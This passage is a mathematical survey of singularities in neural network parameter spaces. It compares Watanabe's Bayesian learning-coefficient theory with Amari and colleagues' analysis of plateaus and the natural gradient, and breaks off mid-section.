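# Singularities in neural network parameter spaces: Watanabe's singular learning theory and Amari's information geometry compared

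## Why different weights can give the same network

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing it through simple units, and adjustable numbers called weights determine which function the network computes. Training means choosing the weights from examples. Each setting of the weights gives one function, but some functions arise from infinitely many settings. At such settings, called singularities, the standard large-sample theory of statistics fails. From the late 1990s, two groups in Japan studied the consequences. Sumio Watanabe, at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, used algebraic geometry to calculate how accurately a Bayesian learner predicts. Shun-ichi Amari, at the research institute RIKEN, and collaborators including Hyeyoung Park, Tomoko Ozeki and Kenji Fukumizu used information geometry, which treats a family of probability distributions as a curved space, to explain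 why singularities slow training.

### One hidden unit, then two

Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006), in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, begin with a network they call trivial. It has a single hidden unit:

y = v φ(w·x) + ε

Here x is the input vector, w is the vector of input weights, and w·x is the weighted sum that reaches the hidden unit. The unit applies the S-shaped function φ = tanh, which satisfies φ(0) = 0. The output weight v multiplies the result, and ε is Gaussian noise with variance 1.

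If v = 0, the output is pure noise for any value of w. If w = 0, then φ(w·x) = tanh(0) = 0 for every input, so the output is again pure noise for any value of v. In both cases the data carry no information about the free weight, however large the sample.

A network with two hidden units has a less obvious redundancy:

y = v₁ φ(w₁·x) + v₂ φ(w₂·x) + ε

If the two units have equal input weights, w₁ = w₂ = w, they produce the same signal and the output is (v₁ + v₂) φ(w·x) plus noise. The pair v₁ = 1, v₂ = 2 gives the same network as the pair v₁ = 10, v₂ = −7. Data can determine the sum of the output weights, 3, but not the individual weights. Because tanh is an odd function, when w₁ = −w₂ the data can determine only the difference v₁ − v₂.

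In *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, Fukumizu and Amari (1999) worked out how large these families of equivalent weights are for networks with one hidden layer, L inputs, and a bias (an adjustable constant) at each unit. They took a function that a network with one fewer hidden unit can compute and found which parameters of the larger network reproduce it. If the extra unit has output weight zero, its L input weights and its bias can take any values, so the equivalent parameters fill a flat space of L + 1 dimensions. If its input weights are zero, the unit outputs a constant that the output bias can cancel, and the equivalent parameters form a two-dimensional surface. If it duplicates another unit, they form a line along which the sum of the two units' output weights, v₁ + v₂, stays constant.

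Equivalent parameter settings cause problems for ordinary statistics when they form continuous families, but not when they are isolated points. Swapping two hidden units leaves the function unchanged, and so does reversing the signs of both v and w in one unit. A tanh network with two distinct, active units therefore has eight equivalent parameter settings, which are isolated and generally far apart. Near any one of them, every small change in the weights changes the function, and ordinary statistics applies locally.

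### The Fisher information matrix

Statisticians detect such families with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a model's output distribution changes when each parameter moves slightly. Write θ for the list of all parameters and l for the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to one example. The entry in row i and column j is

Gᵢⱼ(θ) = E[(∂l/∂θᵢ)(∂l/∂θⱼ)],

where E averages over examples that the model itself generates at θ. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, each derivative of l equals the noise times the derivative of the network's function f. The noise averages out, and the entry becomes the average over inputs of (∂f/∂θᵢ)(∂f/∂θⱼ).

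Take the one-unit network with a single input, so that w and x are plain numbers. The two derivatives are

∂f/∂v = tanh(wx) and ∂f/∂w = v x sech²(wx).

The second has v as a factor. Write A for the average of tanh²(wx), B for the average of x tanh(wx) sech²(wx), and C for the average of x² sech⁴(wx). Then

det G = v² (AC − B²).

The determinant of the Fisher information matrix is zero at v = 0, because changing w there has no effect on the output. It is also zero at w = 0, because A and B are both zero there. Everywhere else it is positive, provided the inputs vary enough. *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, Watanabe and Amari's first joint paper, defines a singularity as a parameter at which this determinant is zero.

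The same test detects duplicated units. The determinant is zero whenever some combination of the derivatives, with coefficients not all zero, cancels for every input. At w₁ = w₂, the derivatives of f with respect to v₁ and v₂ are the same function of x, so their difference is zero. In *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons* (1995), Fukumizu studied networks with one hidden layer and sigmoid units, assuming that the input density is continuous and positive everywhere. He showed that the matrix is singular if and only if at least one of three conditions holds: a hidden unit has zero input weights, a hidden unit has zero output weights, or two hidden units have input weights and biases that are equal or exactly opposite. Each of these makes a hidden unit redundant. Fukumizu was developing a method for choosing training examples that needed the inverse of the matrix, so he deleted redundant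 units during training.

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is always positive definite, and singular otherwise. A tanh network meets neither condition. Many other commonly used models are also singular, including mixtures of Gaussians, matrix factorizations, Boltzmann machines and Markov models (Watanabe, 2022, *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*). These models all have a layered structure or unobserved variables.

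### What fails at a singularity

*Maximum likelihood* picks the single parameter that makes the observed data most probable, which for Gaussian noise is the least-squares fit. A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, a probability density over the parameters, and multiplies it by the probability of the data under each parameter. The product, rescaled to total one, is the *posterior*. *Bayesian prediction* averages the predictions of all parameters, weighting each by its posterior probability. The *KL divergence* can be used to score either method. It is the average, over data from the true distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. For two networks with Gaussian noise of variance 1, it equals half the mean squared difference between the functions they compute.

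By the Cramér–Rao theorem, the error covariance of an unbiased estimator (one whose average equals the true parameter) from n examples cannot fall below G⁻¹/n, where G is the Fisher information matrix. In the one-unit network, the lower bound on the variance of an unbiased estimator of w is A/(n v² (AC − B²)), which grows without limit as v approaches zero. Reaching the same bound takes a hundred times as many examples at v = 0.1 as at v = 1. At v = 0, G has no inverse and w has no unbiased estimator, because the estimator's average would have to equal w while the distribution of the data is the same for every w.

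In a regular model the maximum likelihood estimate also approaches a Gaussian distribution around the true parameter, with covariance G⁻¹/n. This also fails for the one-unit network when the data are pure noise, so that the true v is zero. For any fixed w, fitting v by least squares raises the log-likelihood by ½Y(w)², where Y(w) is a standard Gaussian random variable that depends on the noise in the sample. Maximum likelihood selects the w with the largest Y(w)², so the estimate of w depends on the noise and does not converge as n grows. The estimated function still converges to the true one because the fitted v shrinks towards zero.

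The search over w also disrupts the likelihood ratio test, the usual check on whether a larger model fits significantly better. In a regular model with k parameters, twice the gain in log-likelihood should average k. Amari and colleagues report Fukumizu's result that, under certain conditions, this figure grows like log n in networks with several layers. A redundant unit has so many ways to fit noise that the apparent improvement keeps growing with n.

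Model selection inherits the problem. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) chooses the model with the smallest value of

2 × training error + 2k/n,

where the second term is a penalty for the flexibility of k parameters. Its derivation assumes the Gaussian limit with covariance G⁻¹/n. Anyone choosing between one hidden unit and two, however, wants the criterion to work when one unit is enough, and the one-unit functions sit precisely at the singularities of the two-unit model. The assumption fails in the case for which the criterion is needed.

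The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) has a penalty of (d/2) log n for a model with d parameters and n data points. Amari and colleagues also attribute its failure to the non-Gaussian distribution of the maximum likelihood estimate. Watanabe attributes it to the posterior, which explains the mechanism more directly. BIC approximates the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model and its prior assign to the data. In a regular model, the posterior narrows to a Gaussian peak as n grows. The peak's width shrinks like 1/√n in each of d directions, so its volume shrinks like n to the power −d/2, and minus the logarithm of that volume gives the penalty.

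No such peak forms for the one-unit network when the data are pure noise. Near the origin, the KL divergence is approximately ½v²w² times the average of x². The parameters that almost fit form a cross along the lines v = 0 and w = 0, whereas in a regular model they would form an ellipse. The cross's volume shrinks more slowly than the ellipse's, so Watanabe's theory replaces d/2 with the learning coefficient, which depends on the shape of the cross.

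Published simulations gave conflicting results on whether AIC or the minimum description length criterion, which has the same formula as BIC, works better. Amari and colleagues suspect that the experimenters were mixing regular and singular cases. This is plausible, but it is their interpretation of the reports, and they did not test it.

### Three objects that are easily confused

Amari, Park and Ozeki use the term *critical set* for the parameters at which a smaller network could compute the same function. This set depends only on the model, not on the data. In the one-unit network with one input, it is the pair of lines vw = 0. Fukumizu's theorem shows that these parameters are exactly the singularities. Watanabe's *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities* starts from the same equivalence, that the determinant is zero if and only if the parameter represents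 a network that fewer hidden units could realize.

The *true parameter set* contains the parameters at which the model reproduces the data's distribution exactly, or equivalently those at which the KL divergence is zero. It depends on the data source as well as on the model, so it can differ from the model's set of singularities. For the one-unit network, both sets are the pair of lines vw = 0 if the source is pure noise. If the source is y = 2 tanh(0.5x) + ε, the true parameter set has just two points, v = 2 with w = 0.5 and v = −2 with w = −0.5, and neither is a singularity.

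A two-unit example from Watanabe, in *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, separates the sets further. The network computes a tanh(bx) + c tanh(dx), and the true function is zero. Watanabe gives the true parameter set as the solutions of two equations,

ab + cd = 0 and ab³ + cd³ = 0.

Substituting one into the other gives ab(b² − d²) = 0. Either each unit outputs zero on its own, or their input weights match up to sign and their outputs cancel. The solutions form six two-dimensional planes through the origin of the four-dimensional parameter space. The network's critical set is larger and contains these planes. It consists of the six three-dimensional spaces a = 0, b = 0, c = 0, d = 0, b = d and b = −d. If the true function is 3 tanh(x) instead, the critical set is unchanged, but the true parameter set shrinks to twelve straight lines within it. If the true function needs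 two distinct units, the true parameter set is just eight isolated points, related by swaps and sign changes, and all of them lie outside the critical set.

Geometers use "singular point" differently, for a point where a set isn't smooth, such as where it crosses itself. The Fisher determinant is zero everywhere on the lines vw = 0, but only the origin, where the lines cross, is singular in the geometric sense. When Watanabe writes that the true parameter set has singularities, he means crossings like this one and more complicated points where the set isn't smooth.

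*Behaviour space* has a different kind of singular point. *Geometrical Singularities in the Neuromanifold of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Amari, Park and Ozeki, 2001) constructs this space by treating all parameters that give the same function as one point. For the one-unit network with one input, the lines v = 0 and w = 0 collapse to a single point, the zero function. The sign symmetry identifies opposite quadrants of the plane, which leaves two pieces joined at that point. With two or more inputs, the pieces merge into something like a cone with the zero function at its apex. The product of v and the length of w gives the distance from the apex, and the direction of w gives the position around it. The usual first-order theory of estimation relies on a flat approximation, which a smooth surface has at every point but a cone lacks at its apex.

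### How the work developed

Statisticians already knew some of this. Hotelling and Weyl remarked on the odd behaviour of likelihood ratios in 1939, and Hartigan analysed it for Gaussian mixtures in 1985. Amari and colleagues credit Hagiwara, Toda and Usui with first noticing the problem in neural networks. In 1993, those three used AIC to choose the size of a perceptron, as this type of layered network was then called. They found that AIC worked badly and traced the failure to the model's singular structure.

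Watanabe published a Bayesian analysis of layered models in a Japanese engineering journal in 1998. The general theory followed in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 1999), where he proved how the free energy grows with the number of examples when the true parameters form a set with singular points. *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines* (Watanabe, 2001) is the fuller journal account. Over the same years, Amari's group studied training. In 1998 Amari introduced the natural gradient, a training rule that uses the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. In 2000 Fukumizu and Amari published a journal paper that connected redundant units with plateaus, long stretches of training in which the error barely falls.

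Watanabe and Amari brought the two lines of research together in a 2002 conference paper and its 2003 journal successor, both on true parameters that lie close to singularities but not on them. Amari, Park and Ozeki's long 2006 survey summarizes the group's results on training and refers readers elsewhere for the algebraic geometry, which Watanabe set out in full in a 2009 monograph, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*.

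## Watanabe: singularities and the accuracy of Bayesian prediction

Watanabe's theory calculates prediction error from the volume of the nearly correct parameters, such as those near the cross in the one-unit network. The formula differs between regular and singular models only in the value of one number, the learning coefficient λ, and most of the work is in finding λ.

### From the free energy to a pole

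Following Watanabe's notation, w is the complete list of parameters, φ(w) is the prior density (φ no longer denotes the activation function), and K(w) is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model at w. F(n) is the free energy of n independent examples, averaged over data sets. The entropy S of the source is the average negative log probability of one example under the true distribution. A learner who already knew the source would have free energy nS, so F(n) − nS is the extra free energy from having to learn it.

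The Bayesian prediction for the next example is a ratio: the probability that the model and prior give to all n + 1 examples, divided by the probability they give to the first n. Taking minus the logarithm and averaging gives

G(n) = F(n + 1) − F(n) − S,

where G(n) is the average KL divergence between the truth and the Bayesian prediction. The cost F(n) − nS is therefore the sum of all the prediction errors made on the way to n examples.

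Watanabe first removes the randomness of the data by defining

F₀(n) = −log ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw.

By Jensen's inequality, F(n) − nS is at most F₀(n). A second argument shows that it is at least F₀(n/2) minus a constant. If F₀(n) grows like a multiple of log n, halving n changes it only by a constant, so both bounds grow like the same multiple of log n.

For large n, the integral depends only on how much prior probability lies where K(w) is close to zero. Let v(t) be the density of prior probability at KL divergence t. Watanabe obtains its behaviour near t = 0 from the zeta function

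ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw = ∫ t^z v(t) dt,

where z is a complex number. Suppose that v(t) behaves like t^(λ−1) for small t. Integrating t^(z+λ−1) from 0 to some h gives h^(z+λ)/(z + λ), an expression that makes sense for every z except z = −λ, where it becomes infinite. Such a point is a pole. An extra factor (−log t)^(m−1) in v(t) raises the power of z + λ in the denominator to m, which is the order of the pole. The proof runs in the opposite direction. It extends ζ to the whole complex plane, shows that all its poles are negative rational numbers, and recovers v(t) from the largest pole, −λ, and its order m.

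Putting this v(t) into F₀ leaves the integral of exp(−nt) t^(λ−1) (−log t)^(m−1), which for large n is proportional to n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Minus the logarithm of that gives the theorem:

F(n) = nS + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1),

where O(1) stands for terms that stay bounded as n grows. The differences of λ log n are close to λ/n, which suggests a prediction error of λ/n. Strictly, the theorem doesn't imply this, because a bounded term can still fluctuate from one n to the next, and the early paper assumes that G(n) has a regular expansion. The later theory closes the gap. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, gives λ/n as the leading term of the average error whenever the model can reproduce the source.

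### Reading λ from a change of coordinates

The zeta function is easy to integrate when K(w) is a product of powers of the coordinates, because the integral then splits into one-dimensional pieces. In most models K(w) is nothing of the kind. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that new coordinates can always repair this. For an analytic K(w) ≥ 0 (one that equals its Taylor series near every point), there is a map w = g(u) from a smooth space, covered by finitely many coordinate patches, such that in each patch

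K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) ··· u_d^(2k_d),

and the prior, multiplied by the factor by which g stretches volume, equals a positive function times |u₁^(h₁) ··· u_d^(h_d)|. The exponents are non-negative integers. This is resolution of singularities. Each coordinate contributes an integral of |u_j|^(2k_j z + h_j), which has a pole at z = −(h_j + 1)/(2k_j). Hence λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that attain it.

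The one-unit network with pure-noise data needs no change of coordinates. Apart from a constant, which affects neither λ nor m, its KL divergence near the origin is K(a, b) = a²b², with a the output weight and b the input weight. Take a uniform prior, with density 1/4, on the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1. Then

ζ(z) = ¼ (∫ |a|^(2z) da)(∫ |b|^(2z) db) = ¼ (2/(2z + 1))² = 1/(2z + 1)².

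The only pole is at z = −1/2 and its order is 2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A regular model with two parameters has λ = d/2 = 1, so the leading term of its prediction error is twice as large.

The advantage comes from the larger volume of nearly correct parameters. About 5.6% of the square has a²b² below 0.0001, while about 0.008% has a² + b² below 0.0001. A prior spread evenly over the square therefore starts with about 700 times more probability on nearly correct parameters in the singular case. The crossing point affects only m, because around any other point on the two lines, a single direction changes the function, and the local calculation gives λ = 1/2 with m = 1.

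The regular function a² + b² does need new coordinates, since it isn't a product. Where |b| ≤ |a|, set a = u and b = uv. Then K = u²(1 + v²), the factor 1 + v² is never zero, and the change of variables stretches volume by |u|. So the coordinate u has k = 1 and h = 1, which gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as expected. Geometers call this substitution a blow-up because it replaces the origin with a line of directions v. Hironaka's map consists of finitely many such steps.

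Watanabe showed in *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines* that 0 < λ ≤ d/2 and 1 ≤ m ≤ d for any positive prior. The upper limit on λ holds because an analytic K(w) rises from a zero no faster than a multiple of the squared distance from that point, so the region of nearly correct parameters is at least as large, in order of magnitude, as in a regular model. The Jeffreys prior, which is zero at singularities, removes this advantage.

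### A bound for perceptrons

A complete resolution is hard to find for a realistic network, but a partial one gives an upper bound on λ, because λ is a minimum over coordinates and cannot exceed the value from any one coordinate. A perceptron with M inputs, N outputs and K hidden units (K without an argument is this number, not the divergence) has M input weights, a bias and N output weights for each hidden unit, so d = K(M + N + 1).

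Suppose first that the true function is zero. Call one of the KN output weights α and write every other output weight as α times a new coordinate. The network's function is then proportional to α, the KL divergence to α², and the volume factor is α^(KN−1), so the ratio for α is KN/2. The same substitution on the input weights and biases gives K(M + 1)/2, because the S-shaped function is zero at zero and almost linear near zero. Therefore λ is at most (K/2) min(M + 1, N). A redundant unit contributes nothing if its N output weights are all zero or if its M input weights and bias are all zero, and the bound depends on the smaller of these two groups.

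If the true function needs K₀ of the units, those contribute the full ½(M + N + 1) each, and Watanabe adds the two parts:

λ ≤ ½{K₀(M + N + 1) + (K − K₀) min(M + 1, N)}.

With M = 10, N = 1, K = 5 and K₀ = 2, the learning coefficient is at most ½(24 + 3) = 13.5, compared with d/2 = 30 for a regular model with the same 60 parameters. At n = 1,000, the leading error is at most 0.0135 instead of 0.03. A two-unit network has a learning coefficient of 12, and the three superfluous units raise it by at most 1.5 while adding 36 parameters.

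How close the bound comes to the true value depends on the architecture. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives a formula that also uses the higher terms of the activation function's Taylor series. For a tanh network with one input, one output and no biases, the calculation starts with the number of input weights on redundant units and subtracts 1, 3, 5 and so on, the powers in the series for tanh, until the remainder is smaller than the next power. Twice the bound is the number of subtractions plus the remainder divided by that next power.

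For the two-unit network a tanh(bx) + c tanh(dx) with true function zero, the total weight allowed is 2. This covers all of the item with weight 1 and a third of the item with weight 3, so the bound is half of 4/3, or 2/3. Watanabe's bound for this network is 1, and the regular value is 2. With a single input, Kurumadani finds that the formula agrees with the exact coefficient known from earlier work. With many inputs, the formula's bound may be no lower than Watanabe's. Both formulas give 12.5 for the network with ten inputs and five units when the biases are left out.

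### The best size changes with the number of examples

Real data rarely come from a function that the network can represent exactly. For that case Watanabe considers, for each k from 0 to K, the best approximation that uses k of the hidden units. Let E(k) be its KL divergence from the truth and λ(k) the perceptron bound with k in place of K₀. Then

F(n) − nS ≤ min over k of [nE(k) + λ(k) log n] + O(1).

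The error term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only like log n. With few examples, a small k gives the lowest value even if it fits badly, but as n grows, a larger k does.

Take K = 2, M = 10 and N = 1. The coefficients are λ(1) = 6.5 and λ(2) = 12. Let the one-unit error term be 0.01n and the two-unit error negligible. At n = 1,000 the one-unit expression is 54.9 and the two-unit expression 82.9. At n = 10,000 they are 159.9 and 110.5. They cross where 0.01n = 5.5 log n, near n = 4,640. (Using no units at all has a coefficient of only 1, but its error term is larger and rules it out earlier.)

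These coefficients are upper bounds and the true values may be smaller, so the switch is illustrative. The theorem also doesn't give the values of the bounded terms. If they differed by 5 between the two solutions, the crossing would move by more than 500 examples.

The corresponding expressions for the prediction error, E(k) + λ(k)/n, cross much sooner, at n = 550. The free energy is a running total, so it still includes the early penalty for fitting a second unit long after that unit has begun to improve predictions. If the bounds were exact, the posterior would stay concentrated on one-unit solutions between 550 and 4,640 examples, even though two-unit solutions would predict better. In his 2024 review, Watanabe notes that, in general, the region with the lowest free energy need not be the one with the lowest prediction error. He describes the change of region as a phase transition, a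 jump that occurs as the number of examples grows, and warns that such jumps make it difficult to tell whether learning is going wrong.

### Assumptions and exact values

The theorem requires the log-likelihood to be an analytic function of the parameters, which must lie in a bounded, closed region. Tanh networks satisfy the first condition. Networks of ReLU units, whose response has a kink at zero, don't satisfy it directly, though Kurumadani cites a separate result by Miki Aoyagi for them. The examples must also be independent draws from one source. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) describes the extension to dependent data as an open research direction. When the model cannot reproduce the source, Watanabe also requires the variance of the log-likelihood ratio to stay within a fixed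 multiple of its mean.

Two further assumptions matter more in practice. The formula describes the limit of large n, and Watanabe remarks that even a huge data set is far from infinite for a deep network. It also assumes prediction with the exact posterior, which nobody can compute for such a network. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) therefore treats the restriction to Bayesian methods as a limit on the theory's scope. How the theory bears on gradient training is a separate question.

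Few exact coefficients are known because Hironaka's theorem guarantees that a resolution exists but doesn't give a practical way to compute it. Researchers have worked out the coefficients by hand for particular families of models, including Gaussian mixtures, Boltzmann machines and, in Aoyagi's 2024 work, linear networks of any depth. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues give the first algorithm that finds the coefficient exactly for every polynomial in two variables. It plots the exponents of each term as a point, forms the region above and to the right of these points, and finds where the diagonal enters it. After a suitable change of coordinates, λ is one divided by either coordinate of that entry point. For a²b² the diagonal enters at (2, 2), which gives 1/2 again, and for a² + b² it enters at (1, 1), which gives 1. Applying the algorithm to polynomial networks with only two weights, reused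 in every layer, shows that λ can fall as layers are added.

Watanabe's later criteria, WAIC and WBIC, do not require knowing λ. WAIC estimates prediction error by taking the posterior variance of each example's log-likelihood, averaging it over the examples, and adding the result to the training error. WBIC estimates the free energy by averaging the negative log-likelihood of the data over a posterior in which the likelihood is raised to the power 1/log n.

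### Estimating λ around one trained solution

WBIC is also the basis of the method now used for large networks. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) restricts Watanabe's volume calculation to a small ball around one local minimum w* of the loss. Within the ball, the volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^λ(w*), again up to a power of log ε. The exponent λ(w*) is the local learning coefficient.

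Their estimator is

λ̂ = nβ [average of L(w) − L(w*)], with β = 1/log n,

where L is the training loss per example. The average runs over parameters w drawn with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²), and the last term keeps the draws near w*. The reason it works follows from v(t). If nearby parameters have excess loss t with density proportional to t^(λ−1), weighting them by exp(−nβt) gives an average excess of λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ returns λ. To produce the draws, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes gradient steps on small batches of data and adds Gaussian noise to each step.

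The estimates were accurate on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where Aoyagi's formula gives the true values. Lau and colleagues also trained ResNet18, an image classifier, and found lower estimates and higher test accuracy with larger learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum. No true values are available to check the ResNet18 estimates against, so Lau and colleagues rely on comparisons between networks that differ in one setting.

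Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) ran a harder test in *From Global to Local*, comparing five samplers on constructed solutions of deep linear networks whose local coefficients are known exactly. Every sampler could be unbiased at some step size, but for plain SGLD, a significant fraction of runs diverged at the step sizes where the average error was near zero. A version that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients (RMSProp) was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. On a small language model, this version failed visibly when the step was too large, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values.

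No theorem guarantees that these samplers converge on deep linear networks. The known guarantees assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows, but the loss of an N-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree 2N, which violates this assumption when N is greater than 1. Deep linear networks are also a mild test because, as Hitchcock and Hoogland point out, they don't show the full range of degeneracy possible in other models.

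The reference value L(w*) is another source of error. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, tested estimators on u²v², the function worked out above, with noise added to the loss. Even with the exact minimum loss, the averaging estimator should fall somewhat short of 1/2 at the finite scale Cai used, because m = 2 introduces the log log n term. For a real network nobody knows the exact minimum, and the lowest noisy loss seen during sampling is a poor substitute because noise tends to push it below the true minimum and the estimator multiplies the difference by nβ. Partway through training, a network may not be at a minimum, and Cai shows that on a plain slope the usual estimator gives a negative number whose size depends on how tightly the draws are held.

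That dependence becomes severe in language models. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) examined the open billion-parameter model Pythia-1B. With the standard strength of the localizing term, sampling moved each weight by several times its magnitude and changed the model's predictions, so the draws no longer described the trained solution. When the term was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the draws reflected only the prior and carried no information from the loss.

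Ji and colleagues instead confined the draws to a region where predictions stay the same and compared each estimate with the value that the Fisher information matrix alone would give. In that quadratic approximation, each steep direction adds about 1/2 and each flat one almost nothing, so the estimate is about half the number of steep directions. Singular theory gives a different value where the loss rises more slowly than a parabola. For example, a direction in which the loss rises like the fourth power should add 1/4. Ji and colleagues found that the fourth-order part appears mainly when a sampler leaves the region where predictions stay the same. An estimate from a large language model may therefore be a useful measure of how the loss responds to disturbances of a chosen size, but there is little reason yet to treat it as the λ of Watanabe's theorem.

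## Amari, Park, Ozeki and Fukumizu: singularities and slow training

A Bayesian learner averages over all parameters, so Watanabe's theory depends on how many of them are nearly correct. Gradient descent follows a single path, which can run close to a singularity even when the best parameters are far from any. Amari's group asked what route the weights take near a singularity, and why they sometimes barely improve for long periods. Kang and colleagues had already found in 1993 that the weights of a small network drifted to the critical set, where a smaller network could compute the same function, and left it very slowly. In 1995 Saad and Solla, and also Riegler and Biehl, found the same behaviour in more general networks.

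### The cone as a training problem

Amari and colleagues followed the whole path in a model simple enough to solve. The data are points in three-dimensional space with Gaussian noise of variance 1 in each coordinate, and the model requires their mean to lie on a cone:

(ξ, cξ cos θ, cξ sin θ).

ξ measures distance from the tip, θ is now an angle, and c sets the width of the cone. At ξ = 0 the angle has no effect on the distribution, so the tip is a singularity. The behaviour space of the one-unit network has much the same shape, with the direction of the input weights in place of θ.

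Take c = 1 and let the true point be ξ = 1, θ = 0. The loss is half the squared distance between a data point and the model's mean. With learning rate η, the average motion under ordinary gradient descent is

dξ/dt = η(1 + cos θ − 2ξ) and dθ/dt = −ηξ sin θ.

The natural gradient multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. For this cone the matrix is diagonal with entries 2 and ξ², so the motion becomes

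dξ/dt = η(½(1 + cos θ) − ξ) and dθ/dt = −η sin θ / ξ.

The angle changes at a speed proportional to ξ under ordinary gradient descent and to 1/ξ under natural gradient descent. At ξ = 0.1, it changes 100 times as fast under natural gradient descent.

Ordinary descent is slow near the tip because changing the angle there hardly moves the mean, and therefore hardly changes the loss. The distance ξ, by contrast, quickly falls to the best value for the current angle, ξ = ½(1 + cos θ), and training then moves slowly along this curve. If the angle starts on the opposite side of the cone from the true angle, the best value of ξ is close to zero, so the model moves towards the tip, where its angle changes most slowly.

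Amari and colleagues simulated both rules from ξ = 1.5 and θ = 5π/6, or 150 degrees. The loss showed a clear plateau under ordinary descent and none under the natural gradient. In a numerical solution of the equations above from the same start, ordinary descent brings ξ down to about 0.30 while θ is still near 113 degrees. Under the natural gradient, ξ never falls below about 0.6, and θ has already passed 90 degrees when ξ reaches that value.

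The group found the same contrast in a network with one hidden unit and a fixed bias, and in a mixture of two Gaussians. The mixture has a singularity where the distance u between the two centres is zero. With a true distance of 0.75, ordinary descent first moved quickly to a curve in the parameter space and then slowly along it, as on the cone. The group also calculated what happens in the mixture when the true distance is zero, so that the truth is itself singular. In that case u shrinks at a speed proportional to u³, so it falls only like 1/√t, and getting ten times closer to the solution takes a hundred times as long.

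### The best smaller network becomes a line

A cone has one singular point, whereas the singularities of a network with two hidden units form continuous families. Fukumizu and Amari showed in 2000 that one of these families matters most for training. Suppose that a single hidden unit with input weights w̄ and output weight v̄ gives the best fit that one unit can achieve. Copy the unit, and divide its output weight so that the copies have

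v₁ = s v̄ and v₂ = (1 − s) v̄.

As with any duplicated unit, the function is the same for every s, so the loss is constant along this line. Every point on the line is a critical point, where the whole gradient is zero. The gradient for each copy's input weights is s or 1 − s times the gradient for the original unit, which is zero because the original was already the best fit. The gradients for the output weights are zero for the same reason.

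Whether training can leave the line depends on what happens when the copies separate. Let u = w₂ − w₁ be the difference between their input weights, and hold the average s w₁ + (1 − s) w₂ fixed. Expanding the loss to second order gives a change of

½ s(1 − s) uᵀHu, where H = v̄ E[(f(x) − y) φ″(w̄·x) x xᵀ].

Here φ is again the activation function, f(x) is the output of the one-unit network and y is the target. If H is positive definite, separating the copies raises the loss when s is between 0 and 1 and lowers it when s is outside that range. For example, if v̄ = 2, dividing it into 1 and 1 gives a point on the attracting part of the line, while dividing it into 3 and −1 gives a point on the repelling part. If H is negative definite, the two parts swap. If H has eigenvalues of both signs, some separation always lowers the loss, so no part of the line attracts.

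A line that attracts on one part and repels on another is a Milnor attractor. It draws in paths from a region of positive volume, even though paths can also leave it, whereas almost every path eventually moves away from an ordinary saddle point. Training on random examples brings the weights to the attracting part, where they fluctuate along the line, with little change in the loss, until they pass an end of that part and escape. A larger learning rate does not reliably prevent this, since weights that jump off the line may fall back onto it.

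It is less certain how often H has the required sign. Amari, Ozeki and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamics of Learning in MLP*, argue that H is positive definite in many cases because it is part of the second-derivative matrix of the one-unit loss, which must be positive definite at the best fit. But the other part of that matrix is positive semidefinite, so the total could be positive definite even where H is not. With a single input, H is one number, and some part of the line must attract whatever the sign of H, unless H is zero.

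Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, classify what happens when one unit is split into any number of copies. They start from a local minimum of the smaller network where the loss is not zero. If H, which they call the inner Hessian, is positive definite, the larger network has a local minimum exactly when all the shares are positive. If H is negative definite, it has one exactly when one share is positive and all the others are negative. With three copies, the shares ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓ give a minimum in the first case, and 3, −1 and −1 give one in the second. The shares 1, 1 and −1 give a saddle whenever H is not zero.

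Ding and colleagues also prove that splitting a unit at a saddle of the smaller network produces only saddles. Adding units therefore tends to create ways to escape poor solutions, though some can remain minima. Their theorems cover networks with one hidden layer, one output and a smooth activation function. They describe the shape of the loss but not how often training reaches each part of it.

### How the natural gradient escapes

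On the critical line the natural gradient is undefined, because the gradient is zero and the inverse Fisher matrix is infinite. Near the line, the motion depends on how fast the gradient shrinks and how fast the inverse grows. If u is the length of the difference between the input weights, and s and the direction of the difference are fixed, then the two-unit function differs from the one-unit function by an amount proportional to u². Its derivative with respect to u is therefore proportional to u, and so is the gradient of the loss. The Fisher entry contains the square of the derivative, so it is proportional to u², and dividing the gradient by it gives a speed that grows like 1/u.

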